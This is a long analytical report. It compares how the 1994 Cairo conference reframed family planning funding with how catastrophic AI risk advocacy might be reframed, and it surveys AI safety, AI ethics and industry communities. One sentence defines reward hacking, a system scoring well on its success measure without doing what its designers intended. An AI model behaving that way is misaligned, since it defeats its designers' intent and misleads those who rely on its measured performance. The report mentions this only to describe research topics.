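# How a Global Risk Agenda Is Reframed and Defunded: The 1994 Cairo Population Conference and Advocacy on Catastrophic AI Risk

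## Risk agendas, framing and the groups that dispute AI risk

From the 1960s until the early 1990s, governments and aid agencies treated rapid population growth in poor countries as a global emergency, and family planning was the main remedy they funded. In 1994 the UN's International Conference on Population and Development in Cairo adopted a Programme of Action that put women's health and rights at the centre of the field. Donor money for what the UN counts as population assistance then grew several times over, but family planning's share of it fell from 55% to about 7% in roughly a decade.

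An agenda can lose its original purpose while its budget grows. This matters to people who warn of catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death or that humans lose control of it. Several groups with different fears and interests want a say in what AI laws and budgets are for. If spending on "safe" or "responsible" AI rises, funding for work on catastrophic risk may rise with it, or it may fall, as funding for family planning did after the Cairo conference. A reframing might also bring in new allies and preserve a concern that would otherwise have faded.

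### Agendas, frames and coalitions

An agenda here means the set of problems that governments and funders treat as theirs to act on. This is broader than a standard definition by the political scientist John Kingdon, quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Agendas and Agenda Setting*, which covers only the problems that officials are seriously attending to at a given time. This report includes funders because private foundations have paid for a good deal of the work on both population and AI.

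Severity alone does not put a problem on the agenda. Shiffman and Smith (2007), in *Generation of political priority for global health initiatives*, point out that child immunisation and HIV/AIDS have at times drawn great resources, while pneumonia has drawn little despite its heavy toll. International agendas are also harder to locate than national ones. Within a country, one can look to the legislature or the ministry, but at the global level *Cervical cancer and the global health agenda* describes many states, agencies and private bodies with no clearly defined place where they make decisions.

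A frame is an account of what the problem is, who or what causes it and what should be done about it. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, adds a moral judgment to that list. He gives the example of the Cold War frame in American news, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, "atheistic aggression" as the moral charge and US support for the other side as the remedy.

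Entman also describes an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that shows how much wording can affect choices. Participants had to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the experimenters said one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. When they said 400 people would die under that same programme, 22% preferred it. Policy frames usually go further, because they change which facts are mentioned. But Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced readers. New language in a UN document is good evidence of who prevailed in the drafting, but much weaker evidence of what donors did next.

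Some direct evidence on AI comes from a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and the US Congress, reported in Signé's *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). In that study, public attention to AI led lawmakers' attention when people discussed its economic side but not when they discussed its ethics, even though lawmakers were paying more attention to ethics over the period.

A coalition is a set of groups that back a shared programme for partly different reasons. Margaret Sanger, the American campaigner for legal contraception, built one around 1920. *Feminists and neo-Malthusians* (Hodgson and Watkins, 1997) recounts how women's suffrage leaders declined to support her; Carrie Chapman Catt found her reform "too narrow to appeal to me, and too sordid". Sanger turned instead to the neo-Malthusians, who hold that rapid population growth is a major cause of poverty and that lower fertility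 would help, and to the eugenists, who wanted to control which people had children. She had begun as a socialist, but by the end she was promising the poor better health and income from small families, and the elite a "better" race. Hodgson and Watkins attribute the change at least partly to her need for allies, which makes it an early case of a movement changing its frame to build a coalition. They judge feminists and neo-Malthusians to be neither natural allies nor natural opponents, and the two movements met again at Cairo.

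### Competition for a place

Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, treat public attention as a scarce resource for which problems compete. In their model, each public arena, such as the news media, has a finite "carrying capacity", and getting a problem into an arena and keeping it there takes a steady supply of drama. Geels and Penna (2015), in a passage that Marc Hudson's website reproduces under the title *Celebrity status*, summarise the resulting hierarchy: a few problems become celebrities, a larger number hold some attention because professionals and activists keep working on them, and the majority never leave the margins.

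Hilgartner and Bosk's model also includes feedback between arenas that makes problems grow, so it is not purely a contest for fixed prizes. Funding is even less fixed than attention, because an aid budget, unlike a front page, has no set size. On AI, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe a struggle over how to allocate scarce attention, public awareness, preparedness and funding among competing concerns. Attention may well be scarce in that sense, but the growth of population funding after Cairo is a reason to check budgets before assuming that one group's grant is another group's loss.

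Reaching the agenda also does not guarantee that an issue will stay there or lead to action. According to Signé's review of the research, many issues reach government agendas but never become policy. Others stay there for decades under what the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call a policy monopoly, in which a stable group controls both the definition of the issue and access to the institutions that handle it. Such monopolies break when new actors gain access. A disaster does not reliably break them. Its effect depends on factors such as how clear the causes are and whether organised groups are ready to use it, according to work by Thomas Birkland that Signé cites.

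### Displacement, relabelling and entrenchment

Three outcomes recur in the following chapters. Displacement means a concern loses its place in policy texts, its funding or both. Relabelling means much the same work continues under a new name or budget heading. Entrenchment means laws, budgets or institutions sustain the concern after attention fades.

Telling them apart takes more than one kind of evidence. Shiffman and Smith recognise political priority by three signs: leaders express sustained concern, their organisations enact policies, and they provide resources in proportion to the problem's severity. These signs cover words and money but can miss relabelling, so it also helps to look at the work staff do each day.

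| Outcome | Official texts | Budget lines | Work of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | The concern vanishes or survives as a passing mention | Spending on it falls after inflation | Teams close or move to other problems |
| Relabelling | A new term covers the old activity | Similar sums appear under another heading | Much the same people do much the same tasks |
| Entrenchment | A law or treaty imposes lasting duties | Funding renews without a fresh campaign | A permanent body keeps hiring for the task |

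Suppose the salary of a nurse who hands out contraceptives in a rural clinic moves from a "family planning" budget line to a "reproductive health" line. If her work stays the same, the budget shows a drop in family planning spending even though the clinic provides the same service. If the new line also pays for HIV tests and she now spends her mornings on those, part of the drop is real.

Budget shares can mislead in a related way. If a donor gives $55 million to family planning out of a population budget of $100 million, then adds $400 million for HIV/AIDS under the same heading, family planning falls from 55% to 11% of the total even though its funding hasn't changed. The UN's post-Cairo category includes HIV/AIDS, so the drop to 7% does not by itself establish displacement. Establishing it requires the dollar amounts, preferably adjusted for inflation and compared with the number of women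 who want contraception.

Counting phrases in a text can miss views that it expresses in other words. The phrase "population problem" appears nowhere in the Cairo programme, but Hodgson and Watkins find a passage in it that still praises slower population growth.

### Ethics, safety and industry

AI ethics is the research and advocacy community concerned mainly with present harms such as bias, surveillance and concentrated power. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* (Campos and Schiff) traces its origins to engineering ethics, computing ethics and the study of robots and machine morality. Worries about autonomous weapons, job losses and algorithmic bias drove it between 2000 and 2020. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) reports that it gained momentum once deployed systems began to produce visible, documented harm.

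The AI ethics movement typically attributes AI's harms to social causes. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, explain that a safety researcher tends to see a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher sees a system that encodes and scales up historical inequities, and asks whose values the objective represents. The movement therefore proposes giving affected people a part in design, assigning legal responsibility, and regulating AI. Governments have been receptive, at least on paper. Campos and Schiff note that government documents on AI strategy very commonly include large sections on ethics, and they call the movement's success in getting policy attention unusual for an emerging technology.

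AI safety is the community concerned mainly with preventing severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Campos and Schiff trace its organised form to 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for AI, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute first aimed to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. In 2005, after its staff came to think AGI might wipe out humanity, it began working to prevent that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wider public.

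The early members came largely from transhumanism, which takes a positive view of a "post-human" future, and from the rationalist community around Yudkowsky's writings. Effective altruists, who try to direct giving and careers to where they do the most good, joined in the 2010s. They framed the danger mainly as the technical problem of making a very capable system pursue human values. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned this into research that ordinary machine learning labs could take up. One of its five problems was reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its measure of success without doing what its designers intended.

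Around the same time, influence passed from MIRI to people who expected AI to advance more gradually and wanted to work closely with the companies building it. Campos and Schiff single out the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano and the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, whose foundation, Open Philanthropy, became the field's main funder.

The AI industry wants to build and sell AI, and its leading laboratories have also explicitly aimed to build AGI. DeepMind, a London start-up founded in 2010 and later bought by Google, was the first company to state that goal. OpenAI followed in 2015 and promised that its AGI would benefit all of humanity. Large technology companies have more resources to influence policy than the other two groups. Signé cites Khanal and colleagues, who call these companies "super policy entrepreneurs" that draw attention to some problems and away from others, offer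 their own platforms as the solution, and fund lobbying and research. That description concerns Big Tech in general, and the firms do not all want the same rules.

The AI safety movement and the AI industry developed together. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who was then MIRI's lead donor and became DeepMind's first investor. Amodei and Christiano each led safety work at OpenAI, and Amodei left to found a competitor, Anthropic. Campos and Schiff find it paradoxical that the safety movement built strong ties with the companies but largely failed to ally with AI ethics, its more natural partner. They suspect that these ties make some funders reluctant to support anything the companies would regard as hostile. Members of the movement disagree openly about OpenAI and Anthropic, which some consider more careful than other developers and others consider chiefly responsible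 for speeding up AI.

All these labels simplify, as Campos and Schiff say of their own. The best measurements show separation, but they are crude. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties stay within safety or within ethics. Yet 51% of the authors with at least two papers had a mixed record. The separate rates for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) yield exactly 83.1% if every tie involves only those two groups, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each one to a side. "Mixed" is also a generous label, since a single keyword from the other field's list is enough to qualify.

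Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted 3,555 papers by how they treat the other field and placed 95.4% under "disengagement". They define the term as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the category also includes papers that merely leave a topic out, such as a paper on noisy data that never mentions racial bias. They also found that both fields work on opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Kasirzadeh holds posts at both Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind, so the groups in this dispute can overlap.

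Bo and colleagues sort 93 researchers by approach rather than into two camps. They count 32 as technical, 26 as sociotechnical, 25 as working in governance and 10 as normative, meaning concerned with values and principles. They recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a body that brings the two communities together, so their respondents probably get along better than most researchers in those communities.

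### What one historical case can show

If the population agenda did change its purpose while its budget grew, then this can happen to a well-funded global agenda. The case can also suggest mechanisms to look for elsewhere, such as a coalition partner whose priorities attract the new money. It cannot show how often risk agendas end this way. The case draws attention because family planning's share of the budget fell so far, and historians write less often about agendas that survived a reframing intact.

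Causes are harder to establish. Shiffman and Smith studied a single campaign, the effort since 1987 to reduce deaths in childbirth, using 23 interviews and more than 70 documents. They concede that they could not easily control for other influences or say how much each factor mattered. They also list eleven factors that help an issue win priority, but stress that none is necessary or sufficient. For example, HIV/AIDS drew great support although its advocates were divided. The same difficulty applies to Cairo, because the AIDS epidemic, falling birth rates and American abortion politics coincided with the new frame, and any of them could have shifted funding without it.

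Population policy and AI policy also differ in ways that limit the comparison. Demographers could show leaders growth and fertility rates, but there are no past human extinctions to measure, and Campos and Schiff note that the AI safety field lacks the agreed measures of success that environmentalists have. Companies are competing to advance AI, whereas no industry was competing to increase population growth. In population policy, advocates of women's rights challenged an established view of population growth as an emergency. In AI policy, the language of ethics was already common in government documents before fear of extinction became a mainstream subject.

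Some comparisons are still possible within this single case. The simplest is between funding before and after the conference. If family planning money was already falling before 1994, the Cairo text cannot have started the fall. Donors can also be compared with each other. They endorsed the same programme, so where one country cut family planning money and another did not, something other than the shared wording must explain the difference.

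## Population growth as a global emergency, 1952–1993

In 1950 only three American universities trained graduate students in demography, and most governments, both Western and Soviet, wanted their own people to have more children. By the early 1970s the effort to slow population growth had its own UN fund, the support of the World Bank's president and a declaration signed by thirty heads of state. Frey (2011), in *Neo-Malthusianism and development*, credits the change mainly to a network of demographers, philanthropists and birth control campaigners, most of them North American. He suspects that without them population might have become a public problem much later.

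### The neo-Malthusian case

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman, argued in 1798 that population grows by multiplication but the food supply only by addition, so hunger must eventually check population growth. Europe avoided this outcome, which Sharpless (1995), in *World Population Growth, Family Planning, and American Foreign Policy*, attributes to better farming, imported food, mass emigration and, most important in the long run, smaller families. Demographers generalised this history into the "demographic transition", in which a country's death rate falls first, its population grows quickly, and its birth rate then falls as the economy develops.

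After 1945, cheap public health measures lowered death rates in Asia, Africa and Latin America before those regions had industrialised, but birth rates did not fall. World population had grown by about 1.0% a year in the two decades before the war. In the 1950s the rate reached 1.8%, and in the poorer regions it passed 2%, a rate that doubles a population in 35 years.

According to Hodgson and Watkins, demographers believed that rapid population growth was holding back industrialisation, and that only industrialisation would bring births down. At first they saw no humane solution, because they assumed that peasants would not want contraceptives. By the mid-1950s most had changed their minds, encouraged by research on a contraceptive pill and by birth control campaigners, who had always insisted that people would limit their families if given the means.

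In 1958 Ansley Coale and Edgar Hoover made an economic argument for slowing population growth, using India as their case. Children need food, health care and schooling for years before they earn anything, so a country with many children per worker spends more of its income on them and saves less. That leaves less to invest in factories and roads, and output per person grows more slowly. On this reasoning, funding contraceptive clinics was an investment in development.

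Cold War strategists also argued that people whose hopes rose faster than their incomes would turn to communism. Hugh Moore, president of the Dixie Cup Corporation, put a picture of an exploding atomic bomb on the cover of his pamphlet *The Population Bomb*, and the State Department's Foreign Service School assigned it to students.

The evidence for these claims was uneven. Censuses clearly showed that populations were growing fast. The claimed effect on savings came from a model, and Simon Kuznets, an economist who later won the Nobel Prize, was among those who disputed it. The link to communism was mostly conjecture.

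### Foundations and birth control advocates

In 1952 John D. Rockefeller 3rd, a philanthropist who feared both global poverty and its effect on Western security, convened a conference on population and founded the Population Council. The Ford Foundation began to fund population work the same year. Frey puts its spending on research and programmes at $270 million by the end of the 1960s. Over fifteen years, the foundation helped set up sixteen graduate programmes in the United States.

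Hodgson and Watkins also describe a routine that the foundations and their allies developed for winning over governments. A foundation paid for a country's nationals to study demography in America, where they learned to see population growth as a crisis. Researchers then surveyed the local population's knowledge, attitudes and practice of contraception, and used the answers to persuade sceptical officials that a "ready market" existed. A private association opened a few clinics to show that such services could work. The last step was to ask the government for a national programme.

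The private associations belonged to the International Planned Parenthood Federation (IPPF), which Margaret Sanger and others had founded in Bombay in 1952. Its members wanted women to control their own fertility. Steven Sinding, who ran the US government's population programme in the 1980s and later the IPPF, describes their dilemma over funding in *Reflections on the Changing Nature of the Population Movement* (2016). He writes that many members opposed taking money from people whom much of the developing world associated with neo-colonialism, but that the sums on offer soon made cooperation "irresistible and inevitable".

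Some demographers thought the IPPF's clinics catered too much to women, and one recommended condoms and withdrawal for India because these needed no medical staff. They came to support female methods after finding little interest among men.

Sinding calls the result an unstable alliance. Hodgson and Watkins think the alliance went deeper, noting that Sanger had been a convinced neo-Malthusian for decades. Both descriptions fit, because the partners agreed on supplying contraceptives to women who wanted them but not on what to do about a woman who wanted six children. The family planners would have left the choice to her, while some demographers and governments thought the matter too urgent for that.

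### One large donor

President Eisenhower kept the US government out of population programs. In 1959 a committee he had appointed to review foreign aid, led by the retired general William Draper, recommended helping countries that wanted to slow their population growth. Eisenhower publicly rejected the idea, partly because he expected Catholic taxpayers to object.

Concern about population growth then spread quickly. President Johnson promised action on it in his State of the Union address of January 1965. Senator Ernest Gruening held hearings that year and the next, and many of the main witnesses came from the foundations and organisations that had built the field in the 1950s. By 1970 more than 88% of Americans believed that the world had a population problem.

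The US Agency for International Development (USAID) started its first family planning programme in 1965. It had provided only about $10.5 million by 1967, but annual American funding passed $100 million in 1974 (Lasher 2015, *50 Years of U.S. International Family Planning Assistance*). Draper and other Americans also pressed for a UN Fund for Population Activities (UNFPA), which opened in 1969, and the United States paid up to 40% of its early budget. The Ford and Rockefeller foundations cut their population grants heavily after 1974, which left the movement more dependent on public money.

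Sinding estimates that USAID supplied about half of the outside money for population programmes, so a US election could put half of that money at risk. The clinics themselves were less exposed to this risk. World Bank figures for 1982 put total spending on family planning programmes at just under $2 billion, of which about $330 million, or a sixth, was international aid. India and China account for much of such totals, so smaller and poorer countries probably relied on donors much more.

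### Bucharest, 1974

The population experts expected the UN's World Population Conference in Bucharest to adopt their programme. Sweden and the United States had led the drafting of a plan with specific commitments to lower fertility. But a few months earlier, the UN General Assembly had called for a "new international economic order", with better terms of trade and more aid for poor countries, and delegates from those countries brought the same demands to Bucharest. They suspected that rich donors preferred to supply contraceptives because this was cheaper than meeting those demands, and the socialist bloc encouraged the suspicion.

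The draft received more than 300 amendments, and a majority rejected the American proposal to reduce average family size, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. The slogan people remembered, "development is the best contraceptive", came from Karan Singh, an Indian politician. Feminists such as Germaine Greer objected that the drafts contained little about women. Then Rockefeller, the movement's most prominent patron, told a packed room that the field needed a "deep and probing reappraisal" and more attention to the role of women.

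At Bucharest, governments endorsed family planning as a human right. The final plan affirmed that couples and individuals may decide "freely and responsibly" how many children to have. Few neo-Malthusians minded, and in a secret study after the conference the US National Security Council recommended that American officials use almost the same language to "minimize charges of an imperialist motivation". But the concession weakened the neo-Malthusians' position more than they expected, because if people have a right to choose the size of their families, a government needs no demographic reason to offer them contraceptives and has much less licence to steer their choice.

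In practice, little changed at first. American funding doubled between 1974 and 1981, and by 1991 sixty-nine countries had official population policies. *Bombast in Bucharest*, a left-wing critique in Science for the People, complained that the population establishment had conceded the importance of social and economic causes and then carried on as before. Frey, also critical of the movement, finds that its turn to women's health and rights after 1974 was often more rhetorical than substantive. The experts lost the argument over the text, but their budgets kept growing, so their agenda was relabelled more than it was displaced.

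### Coercion in India and China

India had paid people to accept sterilisation since the 1960s. During the drought of 1966, many families could survive only by taking these payments, and officials later raised them to about a month's income for a poorer household. The 1971 census nevertheless showed that the population had risen from 439 million to 550 million in a decade, and both the government and its foreign donors grew more frustrated.

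In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, and her son Sanjay, who held no office, took charge of a harsher sterilisation campaign. Doctors and government employees had to fill quotas. Some states withheld food rations from couples with more than three children, and Uttar Pradesh made teachers with large families choose between being sterilised and losing a month's pay. Doctors performed 8.26 million sterilisations in 1976, about six times as many as in 1974. Most of the 1976 operations were vasectomies on poor men. Frey notes that later research contradicts some of the stories of people being rounded up in the streets. But the anthropologist Emma Tarlo, who did long fieldwork in Delhi, found that the poor submitted mainly to keep their access to work, housing and hospitals. Voters removed Gandhi's government in early 1977.

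China went further under the one-child policy, which began in 1979. Officials fined parents, forced women to undergo sterilisation and at times imposed abortions after the sixth month of pregnancy. Doctors tied the tubes of 16.4 million women in 1983. They carried out more than 120 million abortions between 1980 and 1990, though no count separates the forced ones from the rest. By Frey's figures, Chinese fertility had fallen by half before the policy started, during a campaign for later marriage and longer gaps between births. That makes it hard to argue that the emergency required the one-child policy.

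It is harder to judge how far the international movement was to blame. Sinding defends it by arguing that the abuses developed in a few countries, that USAID always treated voluntary choice as a core principle, and that critics overreacted. This defence is largely right for China, where foreign organisations contributed very little to the programme. The leading population organisations had also rejected the most drastic proposals of the time, such as Paul and Anne Ehrlich's proposed law against having a third child.

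The defence is weaker for India. For years, foreign donors had supported a programme of targets and payments there, and the Population Council's president, Bernard Berelson, wrote about coercive measures such as Singapore's with what Frey calls thinly veiled admiration. UNFPA and the Swedish and Norwegian aid agencies continued their support during the Emergency. Sweden's government withdrew only after a public outcry at home.

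### The American reversal of 1984

The next UN population conference met in Mexico City in August 1984, three months before a US presidential election. President Reagan had courted voters who opposed abortion, and they would have seen any official alarm about population as an excuse for abortion. A memo of 30 May in the Reagan Library's *International Conference on Population* (1984) shows that the White House's policy office, not the State Department, prepared the American position.

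In a revised draft from July, held in the Reagan Library's *United Nations Population, Aid, Abortion (2)* (1984), White House staff wrote that population growth is "of itself, a neutral phenomenon" and becomes a problem only in combination with other things, above all state control of the economy. They argued that where farmers and entrepreneurs could keep their rewards, living standards would rise and birth rates would fall on their own. The economist Julian Simon had gone further, arguing that additional people are an economic asset, and he repeated this claim just before the conference in the Heritage Foundation's *Treating People as an Asset* (1984).

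The draft is less of a break with the past than its famous phrase suggests. Nine pages after that phrase, it warns that rapid growth "diverts resources from needed investment", which is Coale and Hoover's argument in brief. It also promises to keep funding voluntary family planning.

The lasting change was what became known as the Mexico City policy, under which the United States stopped contributing to foreign non-governmental organisations that "perform or actively promote abortion as a method of family planning" (1984 wording, quoted in KFF's *The Mexico City Policy*). Later presidents have dropped and restored the rule along party lines. It has applied in 23 of the past 42 years, according to KFF's *The Trump Administration's Latest Expansion of the Mexico City Policy*.

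The budget does not support Frey's claim that the movement thereby lost its most generous donor. From 1985 the United States withheld its contribution to UNFPA, citing the fund's work in China. But total American funding passed $300 million that year, and although it dipped afterwards, supporters in both parties in Congress protected most of the direct aid. The other governments at Mexico City called for much more family planning money.

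To protect themselves, USAID's population staff kept their programmes clear of abortion and began to describe them as part of maternal and child health. Many feminists detested the abortion rule but approved of this shift towards health, because they preferred a health programme to one with demographic aims. Shared opposition to the White House therefore did not bring the feminist and population movements together.

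### Failed forecasts and economists' doubts

Paul Ehrlich began his bestseller *The Population Bomb* (1968), which shared its title with Moore's pamphlet, by declaring that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over." He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s and 1980s. Famines occurred, but they killed far fewer people than he predicted. Between 1954 and 1973, the developing world's population grew by 60% and its food production by 75%, so food production per person rose by about 9% even as alarm about population reached its height.

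Economists meanwhile looked for the damage that Coale and Hoover's model implied and had trouble finding it. In 1986 a working group of the US National Research Council published a review of the evidence, *Population Growth and Economic Development*. The group wrote in its introduction that the costs of growth had long seemed self-evident and that governments had based policy on "commonsense impressions". It then examined the supposed harms one at a time.

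They found little evidence that a young or fast-growing population saves less, which removed the main support of the 1958 argument. They also did not expect slower growth to keep the world from running out of minerals, because rising prices prompt people to find substitutes. They found the case for other harms stronger, concluding that slower growth would probably mean more spending on each child's health and schooling, less damage to shared resources such as air, water and forests, and smaller gaps between social classes.

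The group also made a rough estimate of the total benefit. It assumed that output depends equally on labour and capital. If the labour force grew one percentage point more slowly each year, each worker would have more equipment to use, and income per person would grow half a point faster. To slow growth by that one point, a country would have to cut its births from 37 to 27 per thousand people. After thirty years, people would be about 16% richer than they would otherwise have been (1.005³⁰ ≈ 1.16). By comparison, China's farm reforms raised real rural incomes by 15% a year between 1979 and 1984, nearly as much in one year as slower population growth would in thirty.

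The working group still concluded that slower growth would help most developing countries. It supported voluntary family planning programmes, in part because they let couples have the number of children they want, but it was much more doubtful about drastic legal or financial penalties. Its report therefore corrected the view that population growth was an emergency, but gave little support for closing family planning clinics.

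Accounts of its influence differ. Hodgson and Watkins say it seriously weakened the development argument for population programmes. *Can There Be Too Much Human Capital?* describes it as ignored outside a few scholarly reviews. It certainly reached economists. In *The Population Explosion*, one of them, Kelley (1986), soon presented its "revisionist" conclusions to a meeting of plant scientists. There is no sign that it led to budget cuts.

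### Falling fertility and the end of the Cold War

According to Sinding, the share of women of reproductive age in Asia, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America who used contraception rose from under 10% in the mid-1960s to nearly 60% by the mid-1990s. Average births per woman fell from about six to just over two and a half. Sinding had spent his career on the effort and his figures are rounded, but nobody disputes that contraceptive use rose and birth rates fell.

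The evidence does not show how much of the fall in births was due to government family planning programmes. In Taiwan and South Korea births were falling before the programmes began, and in Egypt and Ghana observers found no effect from them. The National Research Council's group was more favourable. It pointed to Mexico, Indonesia and Thailand, where large declines in the 1970s had coincided with stronger programmes, and to surveys that found a great deal of unwanted childbearing. Rising incomes, schooling and city life probably made people want fewer children, and the clinics helped them act on that wish.

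Whatever the cause, the decline in fertility made the problem harder to dramatise. Populations kept growing because so many young people were reaching childbearing age, but this was difficult to explain briefly. Advocates tried linking population to the environment instead, with little success. The declaration from the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro mentioned population only indirectly. The average decline also hid the situation in sub-Saharan Africa, where fertility had hardly begun to fall. The National Research Council's group thought that region especially vulnerable to rapid growth, so interest was fading while the case for action there remained strong.

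The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 removed the fear of communism that had drawn many American politicians to the issue of population growth. Foreign policy officials could still argue that fewer births would make poor people better off, but Hodgson and Watkins thought this appeal to altruism was a much shakier basis for support than that fear had been.

### The agenda on the eve of Cairo

None of this had yet reduced the money. Lasher's figures for American family planning funding, including the contributions to UNFPA, run as follows:

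| US fiscal year | Funding | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1965–67 | About $10.5 million in total | First USAID programme |
| 1974 | Over $100 million | Bucharest conference |
| 1981 | Over $200 million | Reagan takes office |
| 1985 | Over $300 million | Mexico City policy in force; UNFPA cut off |
| 1995 | Nearly $580 million | Congress approves the sum in August 1994, weeks before Cairo |

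Inflation accounts for part of the rise, but Lasher finds that funding also peaked in 1995 in constant dollars. American family planning funding was therefore not declining before the Cairo conference. After taking office in 1993, President Clinton dropped the Mexico City policy and restored the UNFPA contribution, so domestic politics affected the budget more in those years than the loss of a Cold War motive did.

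Some ideas had deservedly lost favour by then. The predictions of mass starvation were wrong, the savings argument had found little support, and targets backed by penalties had led to serious abuse. Frey notes that by the end of the 1980s, words such as "overpopulation" had also fallen into disrepute, and people who wanted slower growth had come under suspicion even if they opposed all compulsion. Yet the National Research Council's group had found that slower growth brings a real but modest benefit, and that many women were having children they did not want. Sinding wrote in 2016 that nothing in 45 years had changed his view that slower growth makes other problems easier to solve.

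He had tried to rescue that view in 1992, when he was at the Rockefeller Foundation and feminist groups were already campaigning to change the direction of population policy. In a paper for the IPPF's fortieth anniversary conference in New Delhi, he calculated that if programmes simply met the existing unmet need, serving women who wanted to delay or stop childbearing but used no contraception, birth rates would fall further than most governments' targets required. He argued that governments could therefore drop the targets with no loss to the demographers.

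## The Cairo conference of 1994

When Sinding proposed replacing targets with unmet need, feminists had already been campaigning to change population policy for most of a decade. Women's groups, foundations and American officials had agreed on most of the new approach before the Cairo conference, where delegates settled the last disputes. The political scientist Jason Finkle, in *Impact of the 1994 International Conference on Population and Development*, therefore treats Cairo as a long process rather than a short meeting in September 1994.

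Three leaders of the campaign, Corrêa, Germain and Sen, wrote their own account of it in *Feminist mobilizing for global commitments to the sexual and reproductive health* (2016). It agrees with Hodgson and Watkins on the main events, though the two accounts are not independent, because Hodgson and Watkins interviewed Germain for theirs. They differ more over credit, since Hodgson and Watkins deliberately concentrate on Americans, while the three leaders give a larger role to women from Brazil, India and other countries of the "South", the diplomats' term for poorer countries.

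### What the feminists objected to

Their first complaint was about the care women received at clinics. Many governments ran family planning separately from other health services, and staff had to get large numbers of women to accept contraception, preferably an intrauterine device or sterilisation. The programmes had little to offer a woman with an infection, a difficult pregnancy or a violent husband. They usually left out safe abortion too, even in India, where the law was fairly liberal. Corrêa and colleagues add that staff offered few methods and neglected side effects, and that some women fell ill or died after badly delivered or forced contraception.

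Feminists also had reason to distrust the contraceptives themselves. The Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine device, caused so many infections and cases of sterility that it left the American market, and feminists then accused USAID of dumping its supplies in poor countries. Population specialists replied to such worries that, by their calculations, modern contraceptives were less dangerous than repeated childbearing. They may well have been right, but the comparison left out safer methods of contraception that a woman might have preferred to either, and it let the specialists decide which risks she should take.

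Part of this was an argument for supplying contraception better, and none of it was an argument against contraception. Women who suffer side effects and get no follow-up tend to stop using a method, which defeats the purpose of even a programme meant only to slow population growth. The rest followed from the right to choose that governments had recognised at Bucharest. A woman's claim to decent care could not depend on whether economists thought population growth harmful. This was a strong position after the coercion in India and China, and with the economic case for slowing growth much weaker than it had looked in 1958.

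### Allies and opponents, 1984–1992

The International Women's Health Coalition (IWHC), which led the campaign, began with neo-Malthusian money. In 1980 a grant from the Population Crisis Committee, a group that wanted slower population growth, turned a small American body into the IWHC, which supported early abortion services in developing countries. In 1984 Joan Dunlop became its president and Adrienne Germain its vice-president. Both had worked within the population establishment, Dunlop as John D. Rockefeller 3rd's adviser on population and Germain at the Ford Foundation. Dunlop had also influenced Rockefeller's call for a reappraisal at Bucharest. They widened the IWHC's work to women's reproductive health in general, raised new funding from the Ford, MacArthur, Hewlett and Mellon foundations, and from 1985 made grants to local women's groups in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

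Dunlop thought the timing was good. AIDS was reviving interest in condoms and other barrier methods, and attacks from the American right were pushing liberal population experts to seek allies among feminists. She called this "an historic opening". The IWHC also hoped to build on USAID's turn towards maternal and child health.

In a 1987 paper written for a conference in Nairobi, *Reproductive health and dignity*, Germain proposed combining family planning, maternal care and child health services. She listed groups that might support this, including population professionals who wanted women to keep using contraception long enough to affect birth rates. In 1994 she told Hodgson and Watkins that combining existing services was about all anyone could have suggested in 1987.

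Southern feminists had different political backgrounds. Gita Sen, an Indian economist, helped found Development Alternatives with Women for a New Era (DAWN), a network that criticised both mainstream development policy and population control. Sonia Corrêa came from the Brazilian women's movement, which fought for abortion rights during the country's return to democracy and often clashed with the Catholic Church, which had been the movement's ally against dictatorship. Many in such groups suspected that "reproductive rights" was a new name for an old policy of limiting non-white populations, or thought it a distraction from poverty and debt. The IWHC's leaders therefore could not simply bring them a programme written in New York.

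Meanwhile, population experts were seeking support from environmentalists. In 1992 the Royal Society of London and the US National Academy of Sciences issued statements linking population growth to irreversible environmental damage. Feminists fought this link at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro that June. The Women's Environment and Development Organization (WEDO), led by the former US congresswoman Bella Abzug, had gathered some 1,500 women from 83 countries in Miami to prepare. At Rio, speakers in a Women's Tent outside the official meeting spent two days attacking population control. Governments reduced the subject to a brief call for "appropriate demographic policies".

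The Vatican helped the feminists win at Rio. It also fought language on contraception, and it tied its position to an appeal for ending poverty that attracted many Southern governments and activists. An official at the Ford Foundation expected the environmental groups to fight back in the next two years, but they chose not to offend women's groups or Southern partners who blamed the consumption of the rich. By 1994 they were coordinating their proposals with the women's caucus, and the population experts had lost their best alternative ally.

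Rio also allowed the feminists' critics to say that women were "in bed with the Vatican". To answer them, the feminists needed a policy to advocate. Marge Berer, a women's health editor, had called for a "feminist population policy" in 1990, and she urged activists to admit that the world could not support unlimited numbers of people.

### A platform for people who disagreed

After Rio a small international group met in London and agreed on a minimum package of services:

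- voluntary contraception of good quality
- safe abortion
- care before, during and after childbirth
- prevention and treatment of sexually transmitted infections, including HIV
- sex education

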